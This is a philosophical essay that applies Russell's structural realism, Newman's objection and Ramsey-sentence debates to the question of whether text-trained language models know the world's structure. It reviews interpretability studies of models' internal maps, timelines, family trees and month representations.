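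This extension is less secure than the one from crystals to molecules. An octahedron is the same shape at any size, but the system needs the idea of something that isn't a string to extend reporting from strings to lemons. Chalmers's thinker without senses could have this idea, but a learner could not if it knew only what the strict reading of structural realism allows. An externalist can add that s₁ reports a fact about navy whether or not the system understands this. The Ramsey sentence that keeps R would then be true, but whether the system knows it would still be uncertain.

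### People who have seen rabbits

The reporting relation has no exact counterpart in Russell's argument. A percept of the sun is an effect of the sun, and nobody produced it to inform us. A sentence about rabbits usually comes from someone who has seen rabbits or has learned about them from people who have. Newman compared our knowledge of the external world, as Russell described it, to what a blind man could learn from being told about a picture. The comparison fits a text-trained system better than us, because the blind man has an informant who can see the picture, while physicists have no informant who is directly acquainted with electrons.

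A system that does not know what rabbits look like therefore lacks knowledge that people have. Their knowledge does not give the system acquaintance with rabbits, if the transmission argument is right, but it does give us grounds to think that many of the strings are reports that somebody checked against rabbits. These grounds are weaker where the writers also knew their subject only by inference, as with the interior of the sun.

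For a text-trained system, rabbits and meter readings are unobserved, just as electrons are, although the direct version of structural realism counts them as observed. If physicists know only the structure of electrons and put all of it in their textbooks, a system that reads the textbooks may come close to knowing what they know about electrons. It will be much further behind a child with a pet rabbit in what it knows about rabbits, because the child knows more about them than their structure. Even with electrons, the system has a disadvantage, because physicists connect the theory to clicks and meter readings that they understand, while the system has to treat those as unobserved too.

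### What images and tools would add

Russell's principles suit photographs better than text, because the laws of optics connect a camera's output with what is in front of it, and nobody has to describe the scene. The camera also records unremarkable details, such as a cup that stayed on the table. People still choose what to photograph, but they cannot easily leave out everything they regard as obvious.

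Images would also make the Ramsey sentence about colours harder to satisfy. A common system codes each colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue light. Navy is 0, 0, 128, sky blue is 135, 206, 235 and cream is 255, 253, 208, so their averages are about 43, 192 and 239. A system with many captioned images could learn that "darker" goes with lower numbers. Its Ramsey sentence could then require a relation that fits the order of these numbers, which would rule out the order of words in the strings. But this is a further structural condition, so the system would know more about how darkness relates to its inputs and still have numbers where a person has an experience of navy. Web designers also write these codes in ordinary text, so a text-trained system can learn some of the same relations, but a camera adds a source that does not depend on a writer.

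Tools would let a text-trained system check what it reads. Russell thought we are justified in trusting other people's words because of experiences such as hearing somebody say "There's Jones", then looking round and seeing Jones. After enough cases like this, we can reasonably infer that other people have perceptions like ours and that their words express them. A system trained only on text can find that one string predicts another, but it cannot look round to check whether a report is true. If it could consult a thermometer after reading that a room was at 19 degrees, it could compare the report with something other than another report. With tools, it could also choose which part of Newman's screen to treat next.

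Whether a tool gives the system the relata themselves depends on the subject. If a model can run a program, it receives the program's actual output. Both the program and the output may be text, so the model observes part of what is being described. A thermometer gives it a number that depends on the temperature, but not the warmth of the room. Images and tools would give it better evidence about lemons and a more direct causal connection to them. They would give it knowledge of sourness only if it could also have sensations, and having a camera or a thermometer does not settle whether it can.

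### What people have that the system lacks

On the indirect version of structural realism, people and text-trained systems are equally ignorant of what lemons are in themselves. One remaining difference comes from the second premise of the argument from perception, that we know the qualities of our percepts as well as their structure. It is hard to see what the corresponding knowledge of strings would be. Developers give each token an arbitrary identification number. If they swapped the numbers for "lemon" and "Lyon" throughout the data, and swapped the starting weights to match, training would produce a network that worked in the same way.

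Russell judged that if two people saw red and green the opposite way round, the difference would be "undiscoverable and harmless". The two people would still have different experiences, whereas swapping the tokens' numbers seems to make no difference to the system. Unless processing a token involves some experience, the system knows its tokens only as distinct items that stand in certain relations. Even its observational knowledge would then be structural. It could still tell tokens apart and use them as evidence, but it would have no experience, such as the taste of a lemon, to start from.

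People also interpret testimony by comparing it with their own experience. A reader who has tasted a lemon can take "sour" to describe a sensation like the one she had. A text-trained system has to learn what reports are without ever having had an experience to report.

People may have a further advantage if the usual account of Russell is wrong. Elkind and Shipley, in *Why Russell Was Not an Epistemic Structural Realist*, argue that Russell thought we experience some spatial and temporal relations that also hold among things nobody perceives. We would then know what those relations are, not just their formal properties. Text shares a few relations with the things it describes, mainly number and order. In "I came, I saw, I conquered", for example, the verbs follow the order of the events. A text-trained system might therefore know what it is for one thing to follow another in a sequence.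 It has no comparable access to distance or direction, which people would know from experience if Elkind and Shipley are right.

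## Whether structure inside models concerns the world

In principle, a text-trained system could infer some of the world's structure from strings. To find out whether real models do, researchers record a model's internal states and compare them with things like maps, calendars and family trees. Some also change the states to see how the model's answers change. A match with the world doesn't by itself show that the states concern the world, since text has much of the same structure.

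### Family trees with interchangeable names

Psychologists use the term "cognitive map" for an internal representation that lets an animal plan a new route through a maze it has already explored. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tests whether language models build anything similar. The models received short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." They then had to answer questions about relationships that the descriptions implied but did not state, such as who Carol's grandmother is.

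Researchers tested 11 models, with between about 0.6 billion and 70 billion adjustable weights, on 14 kinds of problem, including family trees, comparisons of age and networks of biological interactions. The models received no worked examples. Those with more than about ten billion weights solved most kinds of problem reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. Their training text could not have contained these answers, since nobody had written about the families.

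To find out how the models stored the relationships, Qin and colleagues combined internal states from different descriptions. One description was about Alice, Beth and Carol, and another said that Daisy has a daughter Eve, who has a daughter Fiona. They replaced a model's states at the first "Beth" with its states at the first "Eve", then asked who Eve's mother was. If the states at "Eve" had stored that her mother is Daisy, the model should have answered Daisy. If they had stored only a name and a place in a pattern, Eve should have taken Beth's place as Alice's daughter, and the model should have answered Alice.

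The models treated Alice as Eve's mother. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, although the second mention of Beth was still there. Eve had taken Beth's place in the whole family, not just in one sentence. Qin and colleagues ran 50 trials of each condition with new names each time, and found similar results in all 14 settings and in every model that could do the task. In two further experiments, changing the information about where the names stood in the text made little difference to the answers. The main figures show results for Gemma 3 27B, which can also process images, but the text-only Llama and Qwen models behaved similarly.

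The name and the place in the pattern combine in a simple way. If a(n, s) is the internal state for name n in role s, then approximately:

a(n, s) = name(n) + role(s)

Subtracting the state for Daisy as a grandmother from the state for Daisy as a granddaughter therefore removes her name and leaves only the difference between the roles. Qin and colleagues added this difference to the state for Alice in another description and subtracted it from the state for Carol. Most models then answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles.

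The models mostly stored each stated relationship as a separate link and combined the links when asked a question, instead of giving each person a position in one overall layout. The links could contradict each other. By editing a few stored values, Qin and colleagues got models to name Beth as Alice's daughter but Daisy as Beth's mother, which is impossible in any one family.

### Whether these are relations without relata

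The part of the representation that does not depend on names is close to an abstract structure. With D for "has daughter", it is roughly:

∃x∃y∃z [D(x, y) & D(y, z)]

Variables have replaced the names, as in a Ramsey sentence, but D is still there. On the strict reading of structural realism, a variable would have to replace D too, leaving only the information that some relation holds from x to y and from y to z. Nobody could infer from this that x is z's grandmother, since three people of different heights fit it just as well. The models did make the inference, so they must have known more about the relation. Carnap thought we tell relations apart by their place among other relations. The models may have known D only in this way, by its place among relations such as "mother" and "grandmother", but the study does not test whether they did.

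The finding is not evidence that models know relations without relata, because a system can store the two kinds of information separately and still have both. A person solving a puzzle about Alice, Beth and Carol may also keep the pattern separate from the names, but she still knows what mothers and daughters are. The people in these puzzles are also invented, so there is nothing further to know about them.

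For the same reason, the study cannot show whether a model's structure concerns the world. It is evidence against the idea that models only associate words that often occur together, since the random strings had not often occurred together. But a sceptic can say that the models had learned a general pattern in how people write about daughters and grandmothers. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read the positions of objects from models' internal states. Their study has the same limitation because they made up the arrangements of objects.

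### When a correspondence counts

A structural correspondence with something real would not settle the question either. Williams points out that a model's internal states could match a structure in the world without representing it, by coincidence or because they match text statistics that happen to match the world. On this account, a structural correspondence gives a state content about the world only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system uses the correspondence and the correspondence explains the system's success at a task.

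In the standard example, certain cells in a rat's brain are each most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several theories of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections between cells to find a short path to food. The path will be good only if the connections match the real layout, so on these theories the brain exploits the correspondence.

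Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, requires that the internal relations affect what the system does. If neurons differed slightly in colour and their shades happened to match some pattern in the world, the shades would still represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them. To check this condition in a language model, researchers can change the relations between its internal states and see whether its output changes.

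The second condition is that the structural match must help explain the system's success. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog's behaviour might depend on those states, but the match would not help explain how the frog gets its food. To apply this condition to a model, we have to know what counts as success for it, which is difficult when all it does is turn text into text.

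### Warsaw or Kraków

Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard yet, so most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the change answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

Williams decides between these descriptions by looking at what training rewarded, an approach similar to Coelho Mollo and Millière's. After the move to Kraków, "Warsaw" would still be a success for a model that had only been pretrained, since pretraining rewards probable continuations, but a failure for a model whose later training had rewarded true answers. Mistaken raters are a problem here too, since raters who had not heard about the move would have approved of "Warsaw".

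We can't tell how a model performs a task from the task alone. A model trained only to predict text might still use the real layout of the world as an intermediate step. For example, to continue a passage by a character who is bad at geography, it might start from a country's real capital and then replace it with a likely mistake. A model trained with human feedback might instead rely on patterns among words that happen to give true answers.

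Williams therefore proposes an experiment that varies the two correspondences independently, using cases in which they differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Researchers would adjust the internal states at one layer so that the relations between countries and cities fit the real capitals more closely, and separately so that they fit the most common word pairs more closely. If the model was using the real relation, the first change should improve its performance more. A model with only pretraining would be judged on whether it gives probable continuations, and a model with human feedback on whether it gives true answers.

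This experiment would be worth doing, but its result would depend on which text statistic the researchers chose. "Sydney" may appear with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does overall, but after "The capital of Australia is", people usually write "Canberra". A model that had learned this more specific pattern would do better when researchers moved its states towards the real capitals, so it would appear to be tracking the world. The experiment could rule out only one text statistic at a time.

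### Maps and timelines

The experiments that started much of this debate came earlier and did not separate the two correspondences. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through language models and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal states. They did the same with the years in which 37,539 historical figures died, and with four other sets of places, artworks and news headlines. (Williams describes them as training the language models too, but they trained only the probes. The models had learned from ordinary text.)

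Gurnee and Tegmark measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On names they had not been trained on, the probes of the largest model, Llama-2 70B, scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. They concluded that models learn representations of the real world and not just superficial statistics. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likewise took their maps as a sign that models go beyond statistical associations.

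Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a probe could produce a good map even if the model had none. The model might only store which country each place is in, and the probe could learn where to put each country. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. The average error for the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes usually put its places in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right absolute position.

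For a structural realist, the error in absolute position would not matter much. Zero longitude runs through Greenwich only by convention, and a model could have the right layout in its own coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest something like this, but they treat the result as weak evidence because the model might also store which larger region each place belongs to.

They also found single units whose activity varied with the date of a book, song or film. Holding one such unit in Llama-2 7B at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a work was written. This is evidence that the unit causally affects the prediction, but it leaves open whether the model succeeds because its states match real dates or because they match the way people write about different periods.

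### Moving cities and finding capitals

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested more directly whether models use their maps. They studied two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, using cities in 100 countries. Internal distances matched real ones only weakly, with an average rank correlation of about 0.2 (1 would be perfect agreement). Probes did better at predicting the cities' coordinates.

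They then used the probes to change the models' internal states. If the input mentioned Tokyo, for example, they pushed the state toward or away from the one the probe associated with Tokyo's real coordinates. Pushing it away made the models clearly worse at naming the city's country, and pushing it closer made them slightly better.

Williams raises two problems with treating this as evidence of an exploited correspondence. Neither model had been trained on human feedback, so on Williams's account the right measure was how probable the answers were, not how true. And Chen and colleagues changed only the fit to real geography, without comparing it with the fit to text statistics. The choice of task is a further problem, because a model that knew only which country each city belonged to, not where the countries were, could still name the country. Altering that model's internal states could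 still disrupt this knowledge.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied a factual relation, the one between countries and their capitals. When GPT2-Medium predicts that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, the word its internal state favours changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" after one step adds a certain vector. They saved this vector and added it while the model was processing nonsense such as "table mug free China". The model's prediction changed from "China" to "Beijing", although the text did not mention capitals.

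Across 248 countries and territories, adding the vector made the right capital the model's first choice 21.3 percent of the time, and on average raised it from about tenth place to third. It had no real effect in about 37 percent of cases. Some of the wrong answers were other cities, such as Vienna for Armenia. The method worked only for one-to-one relations, such as the one between a country and its capital.

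Williams treats this as the kind of evidence needed for causal sensitivity, while noting that the intervention often failed. But the same mechanism handled a relation that is purely about text. A vector for changing words to upper case put the right answer first in 53.5 percent of cases, much more often than the vector for capital cities. Finding this mechanism therefore doesn't show whether a relation is about the world or about text.

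A later paper, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), reports that arithmetic on word meanings works only within part of the activation space, and that isolating another part helps with spelling tasks, such as finding a word's first letter. Models therefore separate a word's meaning from its spelling, at least roughly. This does not amount to separating the world from text, because the part used for meaning could represent the contexts in which a word appears, which are also distinct from its spelling.

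### What word associations can do alone

A good way to test whether a model's map goes beyond text statistics is to see how good a map simple text statistics can produce. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) did this with Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of places and people, replacing the language model's internal states with static word vectors, so that no network processes the names. Each word has one fixed vector, which summarises the other words it tends to appear with, and a name of several words gets the average of their vectors.

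Such averages cannot distinguish two places that share a name, so Barenholtz also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, each about one place or person. Each vector summarises the words around links to its article and the other articles it is linked with. The table gives the results for names that have such a vector.

| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude and longitude | Typical error in location | R² for year of death | Typical error in year |
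|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Internal states of Llama-2 7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

A high R² is therefore much weaker evidence of a world model than it seemed. Someone who knew only each place's country, and guessed the average position of that country's places, would score about 0.96. Someone who knew only the century of each death would score almost 1. Word associations carry this sort of information well. The names of places farther east tend to have vectors close to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of places farther west tend to be closer to those of American universities.

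Within countries, the original kind of probe recovered little from any source. The correlation between predicted and real latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for the word vectors. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, no source gave good predictions for it. Barenholtz concludes that this kind of evidence does not distinguish a model of the world from word associations, but does not conclude that language models lack a model of the world.

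One of Barenholtz's results is more favourable to the language model. Small differences within countries had little effect on how the original probe was fitted, because the differences between countries were so much larger. When Barenholtz removed the information about countries from Llama-2's states and trained a new probe on what was left, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict. Llama-2 seems to have a fair amount of local geography beyond the simple word associations in those vectors. It may have learned this geography from richer patterns in text, such as which towns lie on the same road.

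The comparison is limited because Barenholtz tested nothing larger than Llama-2 7B, which is small and old by current standards. The Wikipedia vectors also had an advantage because they were already matched to the right place or person, while Llama-2 had to identify the place or person from the name.

### Why the months form a circle

In many language models, the internal states for the twelve months form a rough circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that this can follow from word counts alone. They began by assuming that how often two months appear near each other in text depends on how far apart they are in the year, apart from how common each word is:

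P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(d)

Here P(i) and P(j) are how often the two words occur, P(i, j) is how often they occur near each other, and C depends only on the gap d between the months. January and February are as far apart as June and July, so C is the same for both pairs. Counts from Wikipedia fit this assumption well.

Simple word-vector models in effect find the main patterns in a table of such counts. When every entry depends only on a gap around a circle, those patterns are waves. The two strongest go through one cycle a year, and together they place month number m at a point proportional to:

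(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

January is then at 30 degrees, February at 60 and July at 210, directly opposite January. Historical years do not repeat, so they form an open curve instead of a circle. A similar calculation based on the distances between the 48 contiguous American states gives patterns that vary slowly across the map. These shapes all agreed well with those in large language models.

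This also helps explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes worked. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a place's latitude or when a person lived, and a simple probe computes such a sum. It may also help explain why Barenholtz's probes failed on missing continents, since a sum of waves that fits four continents may not fit a fifth, even if the model arranges all five correctly.

Karkada and colleagues then removed from the table every count of two months appearing together. The months (excluding "May", which is also a verb) still formed a circle in the right order. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. A handful of very seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

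These results give the text-only view a precise mechanism, since counting words is enough to produce the circle. But Karkada and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why the counts have this form, in which the time of year is a hidden variable that affects how often people use many different words. A model that recovers the order of the months from "ski" and "beach" has recovered the structure of a common cause, much as Russell thought we infer the structure of what causes our perceptions. Williams's side effect and real knowledge of structure would both involve the same chain from the seasons to what people write and then to the model.

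Karkada and colleagues go further and call such geometry a form of perceptual grounding, mentioning that models arrange colours in a wheel. That seems too strong, because their theory explains how a model could get this arrangement from word counts without perceiving anything.

### Which findings separate the hypotheses

The text-only hypothesis has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a model has learned only which words tend to appear together. In the strong form, it has learned far more complicated patterns in text, including what people write after "The capital of Australia is". The table shows how the main findings bear on both forms and on the hypothesis that models have learned some of the world's structure.

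| Finding | Simple word associations | Complicated patterns in text | Structure of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes can predict rough locations and dates | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Llama-2 has local geography that static vectors lack | Counts against | Fits | Fits |
| Changing a city's internal location affects which country the model names | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| One vector turns many countries into their capitals | Fits | Fits | Fits |
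| The months form a circle | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Models make correct inferences about people with random names | Counts against | Fits | Fits |

Two of the findings are therefore hard to explain by simple associations, but none of them distinguishes the structure of the world from complicated patterns in text. Better maps alone would not help much. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh that found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. If one can recover a map of an imaginary place from text, recovering a map of France does not show that the map is about a real place.

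Tests would be more informative if they used cases where text and the world disagree. Barenholtz proposes using places whose described location differs from what their names and associations would suggest. A model that put Moscow, Idaho, in the American north-west would not be relying only on the words that usually appear near "Moscow". But people have written that this Moscow is in Idaho, so complicated patterns in text could still explain the result.

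A harder test would use facts that most writers get wrong. Suppose that hundreds of websites have copied the same mistaken location for a village, while railway timetables and walkers' descriptions imply the correct one without stating it. A model that followed the most common statements would internally represent the village in the wrong place, whereas one that had learned a consistent layout from all its training text might represent it in the right place. The second result would be difficult to explain if the model were tracking only what people tend to write, because its layout would fit the world better than most of what people had written about the village.

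## Newman's objection and the available replies

If a model placed the misreported village correctly, its internal layout would have the structure of the real landscape. But if Newman was right, knowing a structure amounts to little more than knowing how many things there are, unless we also know which relation gives them that structure. Newman aimed this objection at Russell in 1928, but it applies to any person or system with purely structural knowledge.

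### Ten objects arranged like colours

The objection relies on a theorem that is easy to prove. If a collection has enough members, we can define relations on it that give it any structure we like.

Suppose ten colours are evenly spaced around a wheel in the order red, orange, yellow, lime, green, turquoise, blue, indigo, purple and pink. Red is more like orange than like green, because orange is one step from red and green is four. Now take ten objects with little in common: a teaspoon, the Moon, the number seven, Westminster Abbey, a bus ticket, the Pacific Ocean, a left shoe, the letter Q, an oak tree and Lyon. We can give them the structure of the colours in three steps:

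1. Match the objects with the colours in the order listed, so that the teaspoon goes with red, the Moon with orange and the bus ticket with green.
2. List every true comparison of the form "x is more like y than like z". For each colour there are 36 ways to choose two of the other nine. In four of these the two colours are equally far away on opposite sides, which leaves 32 comparisons for each colour and 320 in total.
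3. Replace each colour in the list with its object, so that "red, orange, green" becomes "teaspoon, Moon, bus ticket".

In set theory, the new list is itself a relation among the ten objects. It holds among three objects exactly when the original relation holds among their colours, so the two structures are isomorphic. The same steps work for any structure and any objects, as long as there are enough objects. If there are too many, we can leave some out.

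We could have matched the ten objects with the colours in 3,628,800 ways. Turning the wheel or flipping it over changes none of the comparisons, so 20 matchings produce each list of comparisons. That leaves 181,440 relations, each of which would give the objects the structure of the colours. Someone who learns that there is such a relation therefore learns only that there are at least ten objects.

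Newman concluded that a claim about structure is informative only if it concerns a definite relation. Suppose we take four people, draw a line between any two who know each other, and find that the lines form a ring. We have learned something about these people, because four strangers would have no lines between them. But Russell held that we do not know which relation orders the events we never perceive, so by the theorem we could know only how many such events there are.

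Russell soon wrote to Newman to accept the point. According to Frigg and Votsis, he added that he had always assumed more than structure, namely that perceptions are continuous in space and time with their causes. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published letter is missing a "not", which would change our understanding of Russell's view of the objection.

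### The result for Ramsey sentences

Few philosophers noticed Newman's paper until 1985, when Demopoulos and Friedman used it against Ramsey sentences. They claimed that if a theory is consistent, all its observable consequences are true, and there are the right number of objects, then logic alone guarantees that its Ramsey sentence is true.

This is nearly correct. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), worked out the exact result. Let O stand for the relations among observable things, M for the mixed relations and U for the relations among unobservable things. The Ramsey sentence of a theory T(O, M, U) is then:

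∃Y∃Z T(O, Y, Z)

A model of a theory, in the logician's sense, is a set of objects and relations that makes the theory true. Ketland proved that the Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that meets two conditions:

1. Its observable part has the same structure as the observable things in the world.
2. It has as many unobservable objects as the world does.

One direction of the proof uses the teaspoon trick. Given such a model, we can match its unobservable objects with the real ones and copy its relations across, and the copied relations make the Ramsey sentence true. The other direction is simpler, because if the Ramsey sentence is true, the real objects and the relations that make it true already form such a model.

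Ketland's example is a theory in which moments of time are ordered like the points on a line. If we treat time as unobservable, the theory's Ramsey sentence is only the claim that some relation orders some things in that way. This claim could be true even if time advanced in tiny separate steps, as long as there were enough of something else, such as points in space. Ketland calls the result "physics without physics".

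Demopoulos and Friedman's version was not quite right, because a theory can have only true observable consequences and still lack a suitable model. Ketland illustrates this with a theory that adds a concept of truth to arithmetic, treating the numbers as the observable objects. The theory implies that some number has a certain property, but also that 0 lacks it, 1 lacks it, and so on for every number. All its consequences in plain arithmetic are true, yet the ordinary numbers cannot satisfy it. Such cases need infinitely many objects, so they should not matter for a finite body of text.

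If Ketland's theorem captures what structural realists believe, they believe little more than anti-realists do. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) compares them with constructive empiricists, who accept only what a theory implies about observable things, and finds that structural realists add only a claim about how many unobservable things there are. Even that claim may be vague, since most theories have models of several sizes. *Some Model-Theoretic Remarks on the Ramsey Sentence* (2021), however, disputes a premise of Ketland's argument and maintains that an adjusted Ramsey sentence can still be a middle position.

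### How much of a text would survive

Suppose a system's training text consists of the 320 comparisons among the ten colours, each written as an English sentence, and the system believes them all and takes the ten colours to be different from one another. As with the three strings about navy, sky blue and cream, what it knows depends on whether the reporting relation keeps its meaning in the Ramsey sentence.

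If a variable replaces that relation, the Ramsey sentence is true as long as the 320 strings and any ten things exist. The ten things could be the colour words themselves, or a set that includes the teaspoon and the Moon. Since the system has already seen the strings, all it has learned from these 320 sentences about colour is that ten things exist.

If the reporting relation keeps its meaning, only the colours and their real likeness can make the Ramsey sentence true. Ketland's theorem then no longer applies, because its proof lets us freely choose mixed relations such as reporting. Ketland had found no explicit discussion of how to treat mixed relations and replaced them with variables "pending further clarification".

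Learning from book reviews how one string can report something about another would fix the relation only for strings about strings. It would leave the relation open for strings about colours, where the objection still applies.

The result about Ramsey sentences applies to a neural network even though the network doesn't store sentences, because the points in its activation space are a structure. Steven French and James Ladyman suggested that Newman's objection disappears if we treat scientific theories as families of mathematical structures instead of sentences. Frigg and Votsis report Peter Ainsworth's answer that Newman's own argument was about structures and did not mention sentences. Ainsworth also proved that the most we could know on French and Ladyman's approach is exactly the content of the Ramsey sentence.

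### Observable relations among unobservable things

Ketland's proof assumes that observable relations hold only among observable things. Cruse (2005), in *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization*, rejects this assumption, which the example of octahedral crystals and molecules also contradicts. If "larger than" means the same for molecules as for melons, an arbitrary list of pairs cannot replace it.

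Ainsworth answered with another theorem. The amended Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model in which the observable relations hold of the right things and the right number of things have no observable properties or relations. We would then know that some molecules are larger than others. But we would know nothing, not even structure, about relations that nobody can observe, such as having greater isospin (a quantum property of particles in the atomic nucleus).

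A text-trained system can make some use of Cruse's reply, because strings are ordered, can be counted and have parts. If one war can follow another in the same sense that one word follows another, the system may know that three wars came in a certain order. This would give it some real knowledge of sequences and quantities.

A text-trained system would learn much less about colours. It can observe that "cat" is more like "cot" than like "dog", so perhaps it may keep the relation "more like". But that is likeness in spelling, not in hue. A learner who knows only that red and orange are alike in some respect knows hardly anything, because the same is true of a teaspoon and the Moon, which can both look silver.

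### Laws

Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, point out that theories not only list which things have which properties but also make claims about laws and about what would happen in other circumstances. They propose keeping the terms that express these connections in the Ramsey sentence. For the Geiger counter, the amended sentence is that there are two properties such that, by law, the counter clicks whenever something has both. A list of the atoms that happened to be near the counter when it clicked would satisfy the original sentence but not the amended one, because no law connects being on that list with clicks.

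Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, doubts that a structural realist is entitled to these terms. Before Einstein, physicists thought that Newton's law of gravitation had to hold for any two bodies, but it breaks down for extremely massive ones. Claims about physical necessity have therefore been abandoned, as claims about the ether were, and structural realism was supposed to avoid such claims. Smithson also argues that someone who had only the Ramsey sentences could not tell which term to add to which sentence. For example, a law connects an electron's spin with the force on it in a magnetic field, while the connection between being water and being H2O is stricter. He allows that Melia and Saatsi may have answers to both points.

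If a text-trained system makes this choice by relying on the words "law" and "must" in its training text, it is treating the strings as reports, and whether it can do that is the point in dispute. It might instead get the idea of a law from the strings themselves. In Pietsch's example, changing "dog" to "cat" changes the German word that follows, and a system that learned this would have one case of a lawful connection. It could then form the hypothesis that some properties, by law, make people write "sour". This reply is open to the system if Chalmers is right that a thinker without senses can have the concept of a law, but not if the strict transmission argument is correct.

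### Natural relations

Newman considered a simpler reply, that perhaps we should count only "real" relations, which are more than lists. This would exclude the relation between the teaspoon, the Moon and the bus ticket, which is just a list. He answered that real relations are too easy to find. Suppose a relation holds only between one event and each of three others. We can name the first event a and the others α, β and γ. The relation then holds exactly when two events have names from different alphabets, which is more than a list but still tells us nothing important about the events.

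This matters a great deal for text, where everything has a name. Having names that often appear near each other is a real relation among cities. If a model has learned a structure from how names appear together, this relation will satisfy that structure, even if the model has learned nothing about where the cities are.

Newman thought the only remaining option was to separate important relations from trivial ones, but he found it absurd to make importance a basic feature of the world. In 1983, the philosopher David Lewis accepted something close to the idea Newman rejected. He held that some properties and relations are more natural than others. For example, having a certain mass is more natural than being either a teaspoon or the Moon. Restricting the variables in a Ramsey sentence to natural relations excludes most of Newman's unwanted relations.

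Critics have asked how a structural realist could know which relations are natural. Psillos argues that we have to know what a relation is before we can judge how natural it is. Melia and Saatsi add that being green and being hot once seemed natural but turned out to be mixtures of different physical conditions, so the same could happen to having mass. Dewar argues in *Ramsey Equivalence* (2019) that whether two theories have equivalent Ramsey sentences is an implausible test of whether they share a structure, even when the variables range over only some relations.

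Lewis could reply that a relation's naturalness doesn't depend on whether anyone can recognise it, so a text-trained system could benefit from the restriction without knowing which relations are natural. The restriction would help most with geography, since distance is much more natural than the habits of people who write about cities. It might exclude too much with colours. Surfaces that look the same shade of green can reflect light in quite different ways, so likeness in hue may not be natural enough for the restriction to allow it.

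### Causes

The most promising reply for a text-trained system appeals to causation. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers keeps the terms for causes, laws, natural properties and conscious experiences. On this view, a structural claim about the physical world is that there are natural properties with certain causal connections to one another and to experience. Redness, for example, is whatever property normally causes experiences of red. The teaspoon cannot fill the role of red merely because we matched it with red on a list.

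In his lecture slides *Structuralism and the Limits of Skepticism*, Chalmers compares Newman's objection with a dispute about computers. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that every physical system runs every program, because we can always match the system's states with the program's. Their argument implies that a wall runs WordStar, an old word processor. Chalmers answers that the system's states must also cause one another in the way the program requires. If the program goes from one state to another on a given input, the wall's matching state and input must cause its next matching state, and they don't.

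A text-trained system has no experiences to keep in its Ramsey sentence, but it has strings. It could suppose that there are ten properties whose relations cause people to write the 320 comparisons. This is a substantial claim about the world, because it would be false if, for example, people had made up the comparisons at random. The system needs the concept of a cause to make this claim, but it does not have to know what reporting is.

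Newman's own solution was similar. He thought Russell had to admit that we directly understand what it is for two unperceived events to be next to each other in space or time, a relation he called "causal proximity". We could then know the structure of the world with respect to that relation. Newman recognised that this solution had drawbacks. We get the idea of proximity from our own perceptions and have to extend it to atoms, and once we allow direct knowledge of one thing beyond structure, it is hard to say why we should not allow more. A text-trained system would have to extend the idea even further, from neighbouring tokens to lemon juice and milk.

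Chalmers also thinks that causal structure leaves out consciousness, so even if this reply works, the system would not know what conscious experience is like, just as Mary doesn't know what seeing red is like before she leaves her black-and-white room.

### Structure learned by observation

Votsis (2003) argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that knowledge isn't trivial just because we could have derived the same result from mathematics. Suppose someone counts two piles of objects, with 133 in one and 123 in the other, and gets 256 in total. Arithmetic gives the same answer, but she has still learned something about the objects. Similarly, set theory allows every structure that fits a given number of things, but observation picks out one. We find a structure in our perceptions and infer that their causes share it.

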